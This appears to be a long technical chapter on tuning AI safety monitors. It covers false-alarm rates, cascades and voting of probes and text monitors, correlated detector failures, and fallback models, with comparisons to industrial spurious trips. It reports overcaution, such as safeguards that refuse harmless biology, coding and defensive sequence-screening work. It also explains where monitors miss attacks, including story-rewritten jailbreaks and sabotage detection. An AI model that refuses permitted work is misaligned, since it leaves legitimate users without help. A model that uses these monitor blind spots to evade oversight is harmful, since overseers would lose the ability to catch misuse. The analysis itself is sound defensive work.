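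Even a threshold above all 51 scores can produce false positives. If the next safe response comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 52, so it has a 1 in 52 (1.9%) chance of scoring highest. Chance could easily raise the observed rate to 3.9%, but a rate of 19% is much harder to explain that way if the 51 responses were independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, though, so the calibration set probably contained less information than its size suggests. All six monitors also used the same 51 responses, which may be why all of them exceeded the 5% target.

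An operator can avoid this problem with more data. If a monitor raises no alarm on n independent harmless examples, the false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless examples without an alarm. The running service receives that many requests in 43 minutes.

At first, the operator can estimate the probe's false positive rate without labeling the requests it flags. Because 99.99% of requests are harmless, the share of all traffic that the probe flags is almost the same as its false positive rate. At the loose setting, it flags 1.009% of all requests and 1% of the harmless ones. This shortcut fails at the strict setting, where a third of the alarms are correct. It also can't be used to estimate how many harmful requests the probe misses, because those few are hidden among a million others.

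### Many checks on one task

A monitor that checks the same task repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a false positive rate of a and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 1% false positive rate on each command, an AI agent that runs 200 commands per task would trigger at least one false alarm in 87% of its harmless tasks. To reduce that figure to 1%, the false positive rate per command would have to be about 0.005%.

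Real checks are rarely independent, because each one typically covers much of the same text as the one before, and the subject of a task tends to stay the same. Suppose 2% of tasks are legitimate security work. The probe raises a false alarm on half of the checks in those tasks and never raises one in other tasks. The average false alarm rate per check is still 1%, but only 2% of tasks get a false alarm, compared with 87% if the checks were independent.

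Correlation makes false alarms worse for the people doing those tasks, because they would face an alarm at every second command and trying again wouldn't help. So an operator needs to know what share of tasks have an alarm and who is running them, which the average rate for each check doesn't show.

Guan and colleagues handled repeated checks by calibrating on whole responses. When they tested monitoring of responses as they unfolded, they set the threshold using the highest score that each safe response reached, so the target false-alarm rate applies to the whole response, however strongly the checks are correlated. The same method would work for agents if the calibration tasks were as long as the real ones.

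The harm from a false alarm also depends on when it comes. Stopping an agent at its first command wastes almost nothing, but stopping it at the 200th may waste hours of work or leave a database half changed. The break-even probability p* is therefore higher late in a task, unless the agent can save its state and resume.

### Spurious trips in process plants

Process engineers measure false alarms with the *spurious trip rate*, the number of times a year a safety function trips when there is no hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add up the rates for the sensors, the logic solver and the valves. If a sensor trips spuriously once in 50 years, the logic solver once in 200 and the valve once in 25, the total is 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.065 a year, or one spurious trip in about 15 years. A plant with 60 such functions would have about four a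 year.

Some of these trips come from defective equipment, and others from signals that resemble those of a hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish between sunlight that sets off a fire detector and a real flame from welding. Flagging a recipe because it contains the word "kill" is an error like the sunlight case. Flagging legitimate penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, is more like the welding case. The probe may have correctly detected attack code, and a more accurate probe would still flag it, because what separates a test from a real attack is who is asking and with whose permission.

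A spurious trip interrupts production and stresses the plant's equipment. It can also be dangerous, even though it is called a "safe failure". Hazardous events are more likely when the plant restarts, and the trip itself can cause one. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of an airbag that inflates during normal driving and a valve that closes for no reason at the outlet of a separator (a vessel that splits the flow from a well into oil, gas and water).

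IEC 61511 therefore requires the specification of every safety function to include a maximum spurious trip rate. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, the safety consultant Ye (2020) explains that frequent spurious trips harm safety as well as production. Operators come to distrust the function and may bypass it temporarily or for good, and every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. According to Ye, engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on the probability of failure on demand, and neither standard provides a formula for the spurious trip rate.

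In the pressure-vessel example, an eight-hour bypass raised the day's average risk to about 34 times the target. A function that trips so often that people bypass it can therefore protect less than one that occasionally misses a hazard.

The oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified to federal investigators that the rig's general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting kept minor local alarms from triggering the general alarm unnecessarily. An automatic alarm might not have saved anyone, but the crew lost a layer of protection because that alarm could sound when it wasn't needed.

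An AI operator could give in to the same pressure by raising the threshold a little after every wave of complaints. A written maximum for the false positive rate would help prevent this if it came with a written minimum for the true positive rate. If the probe can't meet both limits, the operator has to improve it or choose a less disruptive fallback. The maximum should also apply separately to groups such as security professionals, because an average over all users would hide a high rate in any one group.

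### False alarms in deployed AI services

Some of Anthropic's safeguards for its Claude models use probes and others use separate language models, but a false alarm affects the user the same way in both cases. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype refused many harmless requests, but an updated version increased refusals by 0.38%. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial, partly because a second classifier checks whatever the first one flags. In the running case, 0.05% would be 500 alarms a day. Even if those included all 100 harmful requests, four out of five alarms would be false.

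Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader safeguards. When they triggered, a less capable Claude model answered instead. Anthropic wrote at launch that it had tuned them conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That figure covers all triggers, right or wrong, and is a share of sessions rather than requests. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistakenly calls it a false positive rate of roughly 5%. If each session had 20 independent requests, triggers in 5% of sessions would correspond to triggers in about 0.26% of requests. The same practitioner reports far more frequent interruptions in legitimate security work, often set off by routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a catalogued software flaw. Both reports can be true, since the rate in one profession can be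 far above the average for all users.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks out of caution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries, because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months.

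The cost formula supports this choice if the possible harm is large enough. If a false alarm costs $0.50 and the fallback prevents half of the harm, the break-even probability is one in a million for a potential loss of $1 million. For a loss of $1 billion it is one in a billion, so almost any question about viruses would justify triggering the fallback. Nobody can measure the expected harm from a single answer about biology, so in such fields the formula mainly makes the operator's assumption about that harm explicit.

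In August 2026, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, then retraining it. Raising the threshold instead would have let through more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but this is less informative than miss rates from before and after the change. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

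According to Anthropic, a new cybersecurity classifier in July 2026 temporarily flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Benchmark results show the effect on agents, because Anthropic offers the same model with strong safeguards as Fable and with fewer as Mythos. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The tasks it failed because of the safeguards were unrelated to cybersecurity.

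Safeguards can also block the people who work on safety. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports what happened when several models had to screen biological sequences for danger. The test used 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences:

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

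Since the task was defensive, every refusal blocked legitimate work, including the refusals on toxins. Refusals were also a poor sign that a sequence was a toxin. Sonnet 5 was only 1.5 times as likely to refuse a toxin as a harmless sequence, and Opus 4.8 was about 4 times as likely. The probe in the running example, by comparison, is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one.

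Anthropic's newest figure is for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before. Like the 85% for biology, this is a relative figure, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the safeguards still block.

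Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers a different remedy for work that resembles welding. Organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Harmful requests are rarer among verified users, so the same probe score implies a smaller p. If they are ten times rarer, the threshold rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. In the running case, the threshold for rerouting to a weaker model would go from 2.3 to 4.6. The higher threshold is right only while the verification works, because an attacker with a stolen account would benefit from it too.

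## Combining several detectors

With one detector, an operator can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. Two detectors that make different mistakes can reduce both. In a *cascade*, the second detector runs only on cases the first can't settle. In *voting*, all the detectors run on every case, and the system trips if enough of them raise an alarm.

### Cascades

A probe's mistakes tend to cluster near its threshold, so a cascade replaces the single threshold with two. Kramár and colleagues used this rule:

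- score ≤ t₀: treat the request as harmless
- t₀ < score < t₁: let a text monitor decide
- score ≥ t₁: treat the request as harmful

Suppose the probe in the running case sorts a day's requests like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Below the band | In the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 30 | 66 |
| Harmless | 919,700 | 80,000 | 200 |

If the text monitor catches 27 of the 30 harmful requests in the band and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade misses 7 requests and raises 1,000 false alarms. The probe alone, at its loose setting, missed 10 and raised 9,999 false alarms. The text monitor processes only 8% of the traffic. But even a perfect text monitor would leave 4 misses and 200 false alarms, because those requests never reach it.

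In the Gemini study, a cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. If every case cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures probably describe different settings.

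Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash's errors began to replace the probe's correct decisions. The cost saving is well established, but the accuracy gain is less certain, because most of the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues found the best settings on the test data.

McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade in 2025. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent a fixed share around the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With the same amount of computing, this worked better than either detector alone.

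Using the median worked because half of their test conversations were high-stakes, which put the uncertain cases near the middle of the ranking. In the running case, the median request is ordinary and harmless, and a band around it would send the text monitor almost nothing worth checking, so a live service has to place the band by score.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic researchers had also tried probes as a first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

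The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* builds on this idea to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange but can't refuse anything by itself. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the system refuses when z is above 0. If the probe score is 3 and the classifier score is −2, z is 0.75 and the system refuses. If the probe score is 1 and the classifier score stays the same, z is −0.35 and the system sends the answer. A strong positive score from one detector can therefore outweigh a weak negative score from the other.

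In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and roughly one in 110 of those ended in a refusal. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack this system and three earlier designs. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
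|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic describes the last design as the most robust, but the counts are too small to show this. At the rate for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not unusual. The eightfold reduction in cost is much clearer.

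OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for the company's internal AI agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

All of these designs rely on the later stage being more accurate, but Alfano and colleagues report a case in which it wasn't. Their probe updates a small internal state at every token, and they trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of agent conversations. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

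The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on the same kind of labels that the test used. Even so, an operator with a probe like this shouldn't let a weaker text monitor override it. Averaging their scores may still help. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining their probe with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model improved the results, even though the model alone did worse than the probe.

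### Voting

Process engineers name voting arrangements by how many detectors must raise an alarm. With *one-out-of-two* voting, either of two detectors can trip the system. *Two-out-of-two* requires both, and *two-out-of-three* requires any two of three.

Suppose each detector misses a share m = 10% of harmful requests and flags a share F = 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, one-out-of-two misses a request only when both detectors miss it, which happens m² = 1% of the time. It raises a false alarm when either does, or 1 − (1 − F)² = 1.99% of the time. For two-out-of-two, the formulas change places: it misses 1 − (1 − m)² = 19% and falsely flags F² = 0.01%. Two-out-of-three misses a request when at least two detectors do:

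3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 2.8%

The same formula with F in place of m gives 0.03% for false alarms. In the running case, this means:

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Harmful requests missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 |
| One-out-of-two | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 19,898 |
| Two-out-of-two | 19% | 0.01% | 19 | 100 |
| Two-out-of-three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2.8 | 298 |

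Two-out-of-three catches more harmful requests than a single detector and raises fewer false alarms, but it needs three detectors. One-out-of-two is a poor choice for this service. In the previous section, falling back to a weaker model saved $500 for each harmful request caught and cost $0.50 for each false alarm. Adding a second detector would therefore save $4,500 by catching 9 more harmful requests, but its 9,899 extra false alarms would cost about $4,950.

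A cascade whose first stage can only clear or escalate a case is close to two-out-of-two voting, because both stages have to be suspicious before the system acts. A harmful request gets through if either stage misses it, so the first stage needs a low threshold. If a first-stage probe misses 2% of harmful requests and a text monitor misses 10% of the rest, the cascade misses 11.8% in total, compared with 19% if the probe also missed 10%.

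*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, letting either of two detectors trip the system if they miss different cases, and requiring both if they raise different false alarms. Requiring both removed all the false alarms in the paper's experiment, but this can't confirm the advice because one of the detectors was a hand-written rule that made no errors on the test by itself.

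Voting also needs a rule for missing votes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with text monitors at detecting sabotage by AI agents. Some of its text monitors refused to score a step, or their provider blocked the request. If a two-out-of-two system counts a missing vote as "no alarm", every such step passes. Counting it as an alarm is safer but can cause many false alarms, because refusals can be weak evidence of danger, as the biology test in the previous section showed.

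### When detectors fail together

The percentages in the voting table hold only if the detectors' errors are independent. Otherwise, one-out-of-two voting could miss anything from 0% to 10% of harmful requests, while its false positive rate would stay between 1% and 2%. So the operator knows roughly how many false alarms the second detector will add, but not whether it will catch any harmful requests that the first one misses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the same kind of bounds for false alarms over repeated checks.

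Process engineers often describe dependence with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share β of each detector's failures has a common cause that defeats all the detectors at once, and that the rest are independent. One-out-of-two then misses

βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m = 10% and β = 0.1, this is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%. A tenth of the misses having a shared cause is enough to nearly double the miss rate:

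| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Missed by one-out-of-two |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

Adding detectors can't remove the first term, βm. With β = 0.1, a third detector that can also trip the system by itself lowers the miss rate from 1.8% to 1.07%, but adding more can't bring it below 1%.

Shared false alarms weaken two-out-of-two voting even more. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms have a common cause, the combined false positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, and the running service gets about 1,080 false alarms a day instead of 100. Legitimate penetration testing is an obvious common cause because it resembles a real attack.

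The beta-factor model treats a common cause as all or nothing, but some harmful requests are simply harder to detect than others. Let θ be the probability that a detector misses a particular request. If two detectors have the same θ for every request and otherwise err independently, the share that both miss is the average of θ²:

P(both miss) = m² + Var(θ)

Suppose the miss probability θ is 1% for nine tenths of requests and 91% for the rest. Each detector misses 10% of requests overall, but 8.3% get past both, so the second detector adds very little. If different requests are hard for each detector, the covariance of their two miss probabilities replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative.

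The Gemini results show some of this effect. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack as part of a story. The last column assumes that the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash err independently within each type of attack:

| Attack | Missed by selected probe | Missed by Flash | Missed by both, if independent within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Long | 3.0% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
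| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Rewritten as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| Average | 16.5% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates would give only 1.9%. The joint miss rate is higher because both detectors do worst on the same two types of attack. It would be higher still if some attacks within each type were hard for both detectors to catch.

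### What a probe shares with the model it reads

In a process plant, a trip normally has its own transmitter. A probe is more like a trip that shares the controller's transmitter, because it depends on the same network that produces the answer. This shared dependence matters more for some faults than for others.

In the triage service, the dependence is dangerous because the probe can't detect an emergency that the model has missed. For misuse, it can be harmless or even useful. A model that can't decode an enciphered request for malware usually can't fulfil it either, so little harm results if the probe misses it. If the model can decode the request, the probe may detect the meaning in the model's activations, while a weaker text monitor can't decipher the request.

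The most direct test counts how many of the model's failures the probe catches. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that people had developed against their company's model, Beam. The attacks succeeded 8.27% of the time without the probe, and 0.56% when every attack the probe flagged by the end of the reply counted as blocked. So the probe missed about 6.8% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals.

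That is almost the same as its 6.9% miss rate on harmful pieces of ordinary test conversations. The two tests used different material, but the result suggests that attacks that defeated the model were not much harder for the probe to detect. But the attackers were trying to get past the model, not this probe.

Updates to the model are another common cause. An update can make the model more willing to answer harmful requests and also shift the activations so that the probe's old threshold no longer fits. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about this second effect. Operators therefore need to retest the probe after every update, even if the probe hasn't changed.

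### What a text monitor shares with both

A text monitor has its own weights and activations, but if it comes from the same developer as the monitored model, the two may have learned from much of the same data. In the Gemini study, the overlap was greater because Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the text monitor and the model whose activations the probe read.

Detectors can also share training labels. For the comparisons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic trained its probe on largely the same conversations as its external classifiers, with labels from another classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier labels a dangerous technique harmless, the probe can learn the same mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also warns that software bugs can work as jailbreaks however good the classifiers are. A bug that drops part of a conversation could hide that part from every detector.

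*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and a further 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more, so better monitors may share more of their remaining errors.

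These figures can't be used as values of β because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas voting depends on how often both are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring that. On a test with more than 12,000 questions, all 37 models answered 160 incorrectly. If every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced about three such questions. Some of the 160 may have a faulty answer key, but the models would still share far more errors than independence would predict.

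### Evidence that probes and text monitors differ

Defenders of combined monitoring reply that a probe and a text monitor process the same request in different ways, so they should make partly different errors. Two results support this. In the Gemini cascade, both detectors used the same network, yet the combination still appeared to beat each one. McKenzie and colleagues improved on their probe by averaging its scores with those of a weaker text monitor, which should not have helped if the weaker monitor had only repeated the probe's errors and added its own.

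Anthropic tested the claim on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. The scores of its probe and its Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and it took less compute. Anthropic chose the weights that worked best on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the gain.

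*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has processed, so a perfect monitor with access to all of that text would gain nothing from a probe. Real monitors are imperfect, and the activations can make a pattern easier to find. In two of the paper's four settings, using activations substantially improved detection at low false positive rates. But at thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, monitors that used both activations and text still missed 36% and 28% of the cases.

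Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much monitors' performance depends on the original activations. They gave models a misleading hint or an injected instruction, then trained monitors to predict whether it had changed the answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run. Others used activations from running the model again on the same conversation after reformatting it, paraphrasing it or adding a system prompt.

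The original activations raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The benefit was notably larger when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior. All the monitors used the model they were monitoring, so the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated text monitor would do equally well. But it suggests that most of what these monitors detect comes from the conversation itself, which a text monitor also receives.

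None of these studies reports the number an operator needs most, which is the share of the probe's missed harmful requests that the text monitor also misses. If each detector misses 10% of harmful requests overall, that share would be 10% if their misses were independent and 18% if β were 0.1. Among 1,000 harmful examples, we would expect about 10 joint misses in the first case and 18 in the second, a difference just large enough to notice. Among 144 examples, the number of hazards in the triage study, we would expect 1.4 and 2.6, a difference far too small to detect.

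The share of the probe's misses that a text monitor also misses can change which monitor is the better choice. Suppose the probe misses 10% of harmful requests. A text monitor from the same family as the model misses 8% overall but 40% of those the probe misses, while another developer's monitor misses 12% overall but only 15% of those the probe misses. One-out-of-two voting then misses 4% of harmful requests with the first monitor and 1.5% with the second, so the monitor that is worse by itself gives the better combination.

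## Sending flagged outputs to refusal, a rewrite or a fallback model

A service has to replace a flagged reply with something, however good its detectors are. Guan and colleagues connected one probe to three automatic responses: a fixed refusal, a rewrite of the flagged reply, and a new reply generated with stronger steering.

They first trained Qwen 2.5 14B to prefer safe replies to harmful ones. Then they fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions, which undid much of the safety training. Under two standard jailbreaks, the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply rose from 5.8% to 50%. With the probe's threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, refusing and rewriting had these effects:

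| Response to an alarm | Attacks that succeeded before fine-tuning | Attacks that succeeded after fine-tuning | Harmless prompts refused after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Fixed refusal | 2.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Rewrite | 2.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |

A fixed refusal can't be harmful, so the remaining 4.2% must be replies the probe missed. Rewriting also left 4.2%, so it made practically every flagged reply harmless. The difference between 12.4% and 12.0% is one prompt out of 250.

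The probe missed 36% of the harmful replies produced before fine-tuning and about 8% of those produced after it. The 36% figure comes from only about 36 harmful replies, but it suggests that attacks which beat a well-trained model are also harder for the probe to detect. The tests by Alfano and colleagues showed little sign of this pattern.

Stronger steering was unreliable, and at some thresholds it increased the attack success rate. Guan and colleagues tried the stronger steering only on models they were already steering, so they never compared the three responses on the same model. On the steered version of the fine-tuned model, a fixed refusal reduced the attack success rate from 63.9% to 5.6%.

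The experiment tested easier conditions than live use. The system waited for each reply to finish, then ran the conversation through a separate 32-billion-parameter model to get activations for the probe. The attackers also didn't adapt their prompts to the probe. Rewriting worked well on this model, but its results varied more from model to model than blocking's did.

### What rewriting does to the strong thesis

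The system rewrites a flagged draft by generating again under new instructions, which label the request and the draft as untrusted data. If the draft helps with something harmful, the new output should be a short refusal. Otherwise, it should keep the draft's useful content.

The strong form of the thesis would forbid such a rewrite, although in this experiment it was as safe as a refusal. But the right reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so rewriting a harmful draft mostly produced a refusal in different words. A rewrite could improve on a refusal only after a false alarm, by saving a good answer, and the measured benefit there was one prompt out of 250. The result is therefore evidence against banning rewrites of harmful replies, but an operator who kept the ban would have lost very little.

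Under the moderate form, the operator would also score the rewrite, because text in the draft can mislead the model a second time. If the probe fired again, the operator would print a fixed refusal, which no prompt can change.

Factual errors are harder to fix by rewriting than harmful content is. When instructed to check, a model can often recognize that a draft explains how to break into a computer. But neither a rewrite nor steering can supply a fact that the model never learned.

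### When refusal is a safe state

Refusal is a safe state when the harm comes from the answer, as with malware, but in the triage service a patient's emergency continues after a refusal. A fixed message telling the patient to call a nurse or 911 is better than silence or false reassurance, but it works only if the patient acts on it.

The refusal also has to come in time, and the code that prints it should delete the flagged draft from the model's input as well as hide it from the user. If the draft stays in the input, the model may resume it when the user asks it to "continue".

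A partial answer is more useful than a bare refusal. In an example from OpenAI, a user requests an exploit for a catalogued software flaw. GPT-5.5 may show only a notice that the chat was flagged, or it may decline to write the exploit and instead offer a version scanner and rules for searching logs, which a defender can use. Unlike the fixed notice, the partial answer needs to be checked, because a model writes it and it could still contain something harmful.

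### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-developed way to hand over control from a capable system that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module, also verified, switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

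Suppose a warehouse cart with a top speed of 2 metres per second is heading for a wall. A learned controller steers it, and the simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. From a speed v, braking at a rate a takes a distance of

v² / 2a

which is 2 metres at top speed. If the decision module checks the cart every 0.1 seconds, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The module therefore has to switch when the wall is 2.2 metres away. Engineers have to verify the brakes, the distance sensor and this rule. They don't have to verify the learned controller, because the cart stops before the wall whatever that controller does.

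No language model can serve as the simple controller in this full sense, because even a small one has billions of parameters and nobody has proved that its answers stay within safe limits. A fixed refusal, a paragraph that a physician has approved, or a program that looks up a drug dose in a table can fill that role.

The decision module is also less reliable in an AI service. The cart's module applies a formula to a measured distance. An AI service relies on a probe that estimates harm from patterns in activations, and the probe misses some of that harm. The service therefore gets only part of the protection Simplex offers, even with a perfect fallback.

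A weaker language model can still be a useful fallback against misuse, because it only has to be unable to help much with the harmful task. Anthropic gave this reason in August 2026 when it explained why its biology safeguards for Fable 5 reroute requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Developers can test whether a model is unable to help, but a weak result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

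A fallback model has to be weaker than the original model at the particular task. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Rerouting the request to one of those models would not have prevented the demonstration unless the fallback's own safeguards blocked it.

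Anthropic replies that a capability people can get elsewhere adds no unique risk. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release a model, but it makes the fallback safe only relative to what other models already offer, and that comparison keeps changing. At launch in June, Anthropic sent Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8, and by August it was sending them to the stronger Opus 5. Each time the fallback model changes, its capabilities need to be tested again.

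The fallback also limits how much a better probe can achieve. If the probe misses a share m of harmful requests and the fallback still provides a share g of the harm, the remaining harm is

m + (1 − m)g

The running service's probe misses 10% of the harm. If the fallback model prevents half of the harm from flagged outputs, 55% of the total remains. A perfect probe would lower that only to 50%, while replacing the fallback with a fixed refusal would lower it to 10%.

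### When the fallback gets the same questions wrong

For wrong answers, a weaker fallback has no such advantage. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the probe flags 60 of the wrong ones and 45 right ones. The service can refuse those 105 questions or pass them to another model. Whatever it does, the 40 errors that the probe missed go out:

| Response to the 105 flagged answers | Wrong answers delivered | Right answers delivered | No answer |
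|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver them anyway | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Refuse | 40 | 855 | 105 |
| Fallback wrong on 20% of them | 61 | 939 | 0 |
| Fallback wrong on 80% of the hard ones and 10% of the rest | about 92 | about 908 | 0 |

The "hard ones" are the 60 questions that the main model got wrong. The last fallback corrects 12 of them but changes 4 or 5 of the 45 right answers to wrong ones. The service therefore makes 105 extra calls to a second model and removes only about 8 errors overall.

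This difference might not show up on an ordinary benchmark. If the last fallback is wrong on 80% of the 100 hard questions and 10% of the other 900, its overall error rate is 17%. A model that is wrong on 20% of everything has a higher overall error rate but leaves about 31 fewer errors, because it does much better where the main model fails. An operator should therefore test a fallback on flagged questions from its own service. The previous section gave evidence that models from one company share more of their errors, so the last row is the more realistic guess for a smaller model from the same family.

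The table also shows when refusal is better than a fallback. Compared with the last fallback, refusing prevents about 52 wrong answers and gives up about 52 right ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Compared with the 20% fallback, refusing prevents 21 wrong answers but gives up 84 right ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good.

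The service could also use the second model as a check, delivering a flagged answer only if both models agree on it and refusing otherwise. With the last fallback, the service would keep about 40 of the 45 right answers. If half of the fallback's 48 errors on the hard questions match the main model's, 24 wrong answers would go out as well, for a total of 64, and about 40 questions would get no answer. If nearly all of its errors match, as they did for two closely related Llama models, the total rises to about 87.

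### Routing in deployed services

Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 already use fallback models. In Opus 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, much like the cascade for Sonnet 4.5. What happens next depends on the subject, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains:

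| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design with possible harmful uses | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

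Content the user never typed can trigger the fallback, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still part of the conversation, switching back may trigger the fallback again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

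Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request. This second check matters for requests that Opus 4.8 could fulfill.

Developers who use these models through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code and a field that gives the reason the reply stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the blocked reply as a complete answer. For Fable 5, Anthropic also reports which classifier blocked the request and marks any automatic retry on Opus 4.8.

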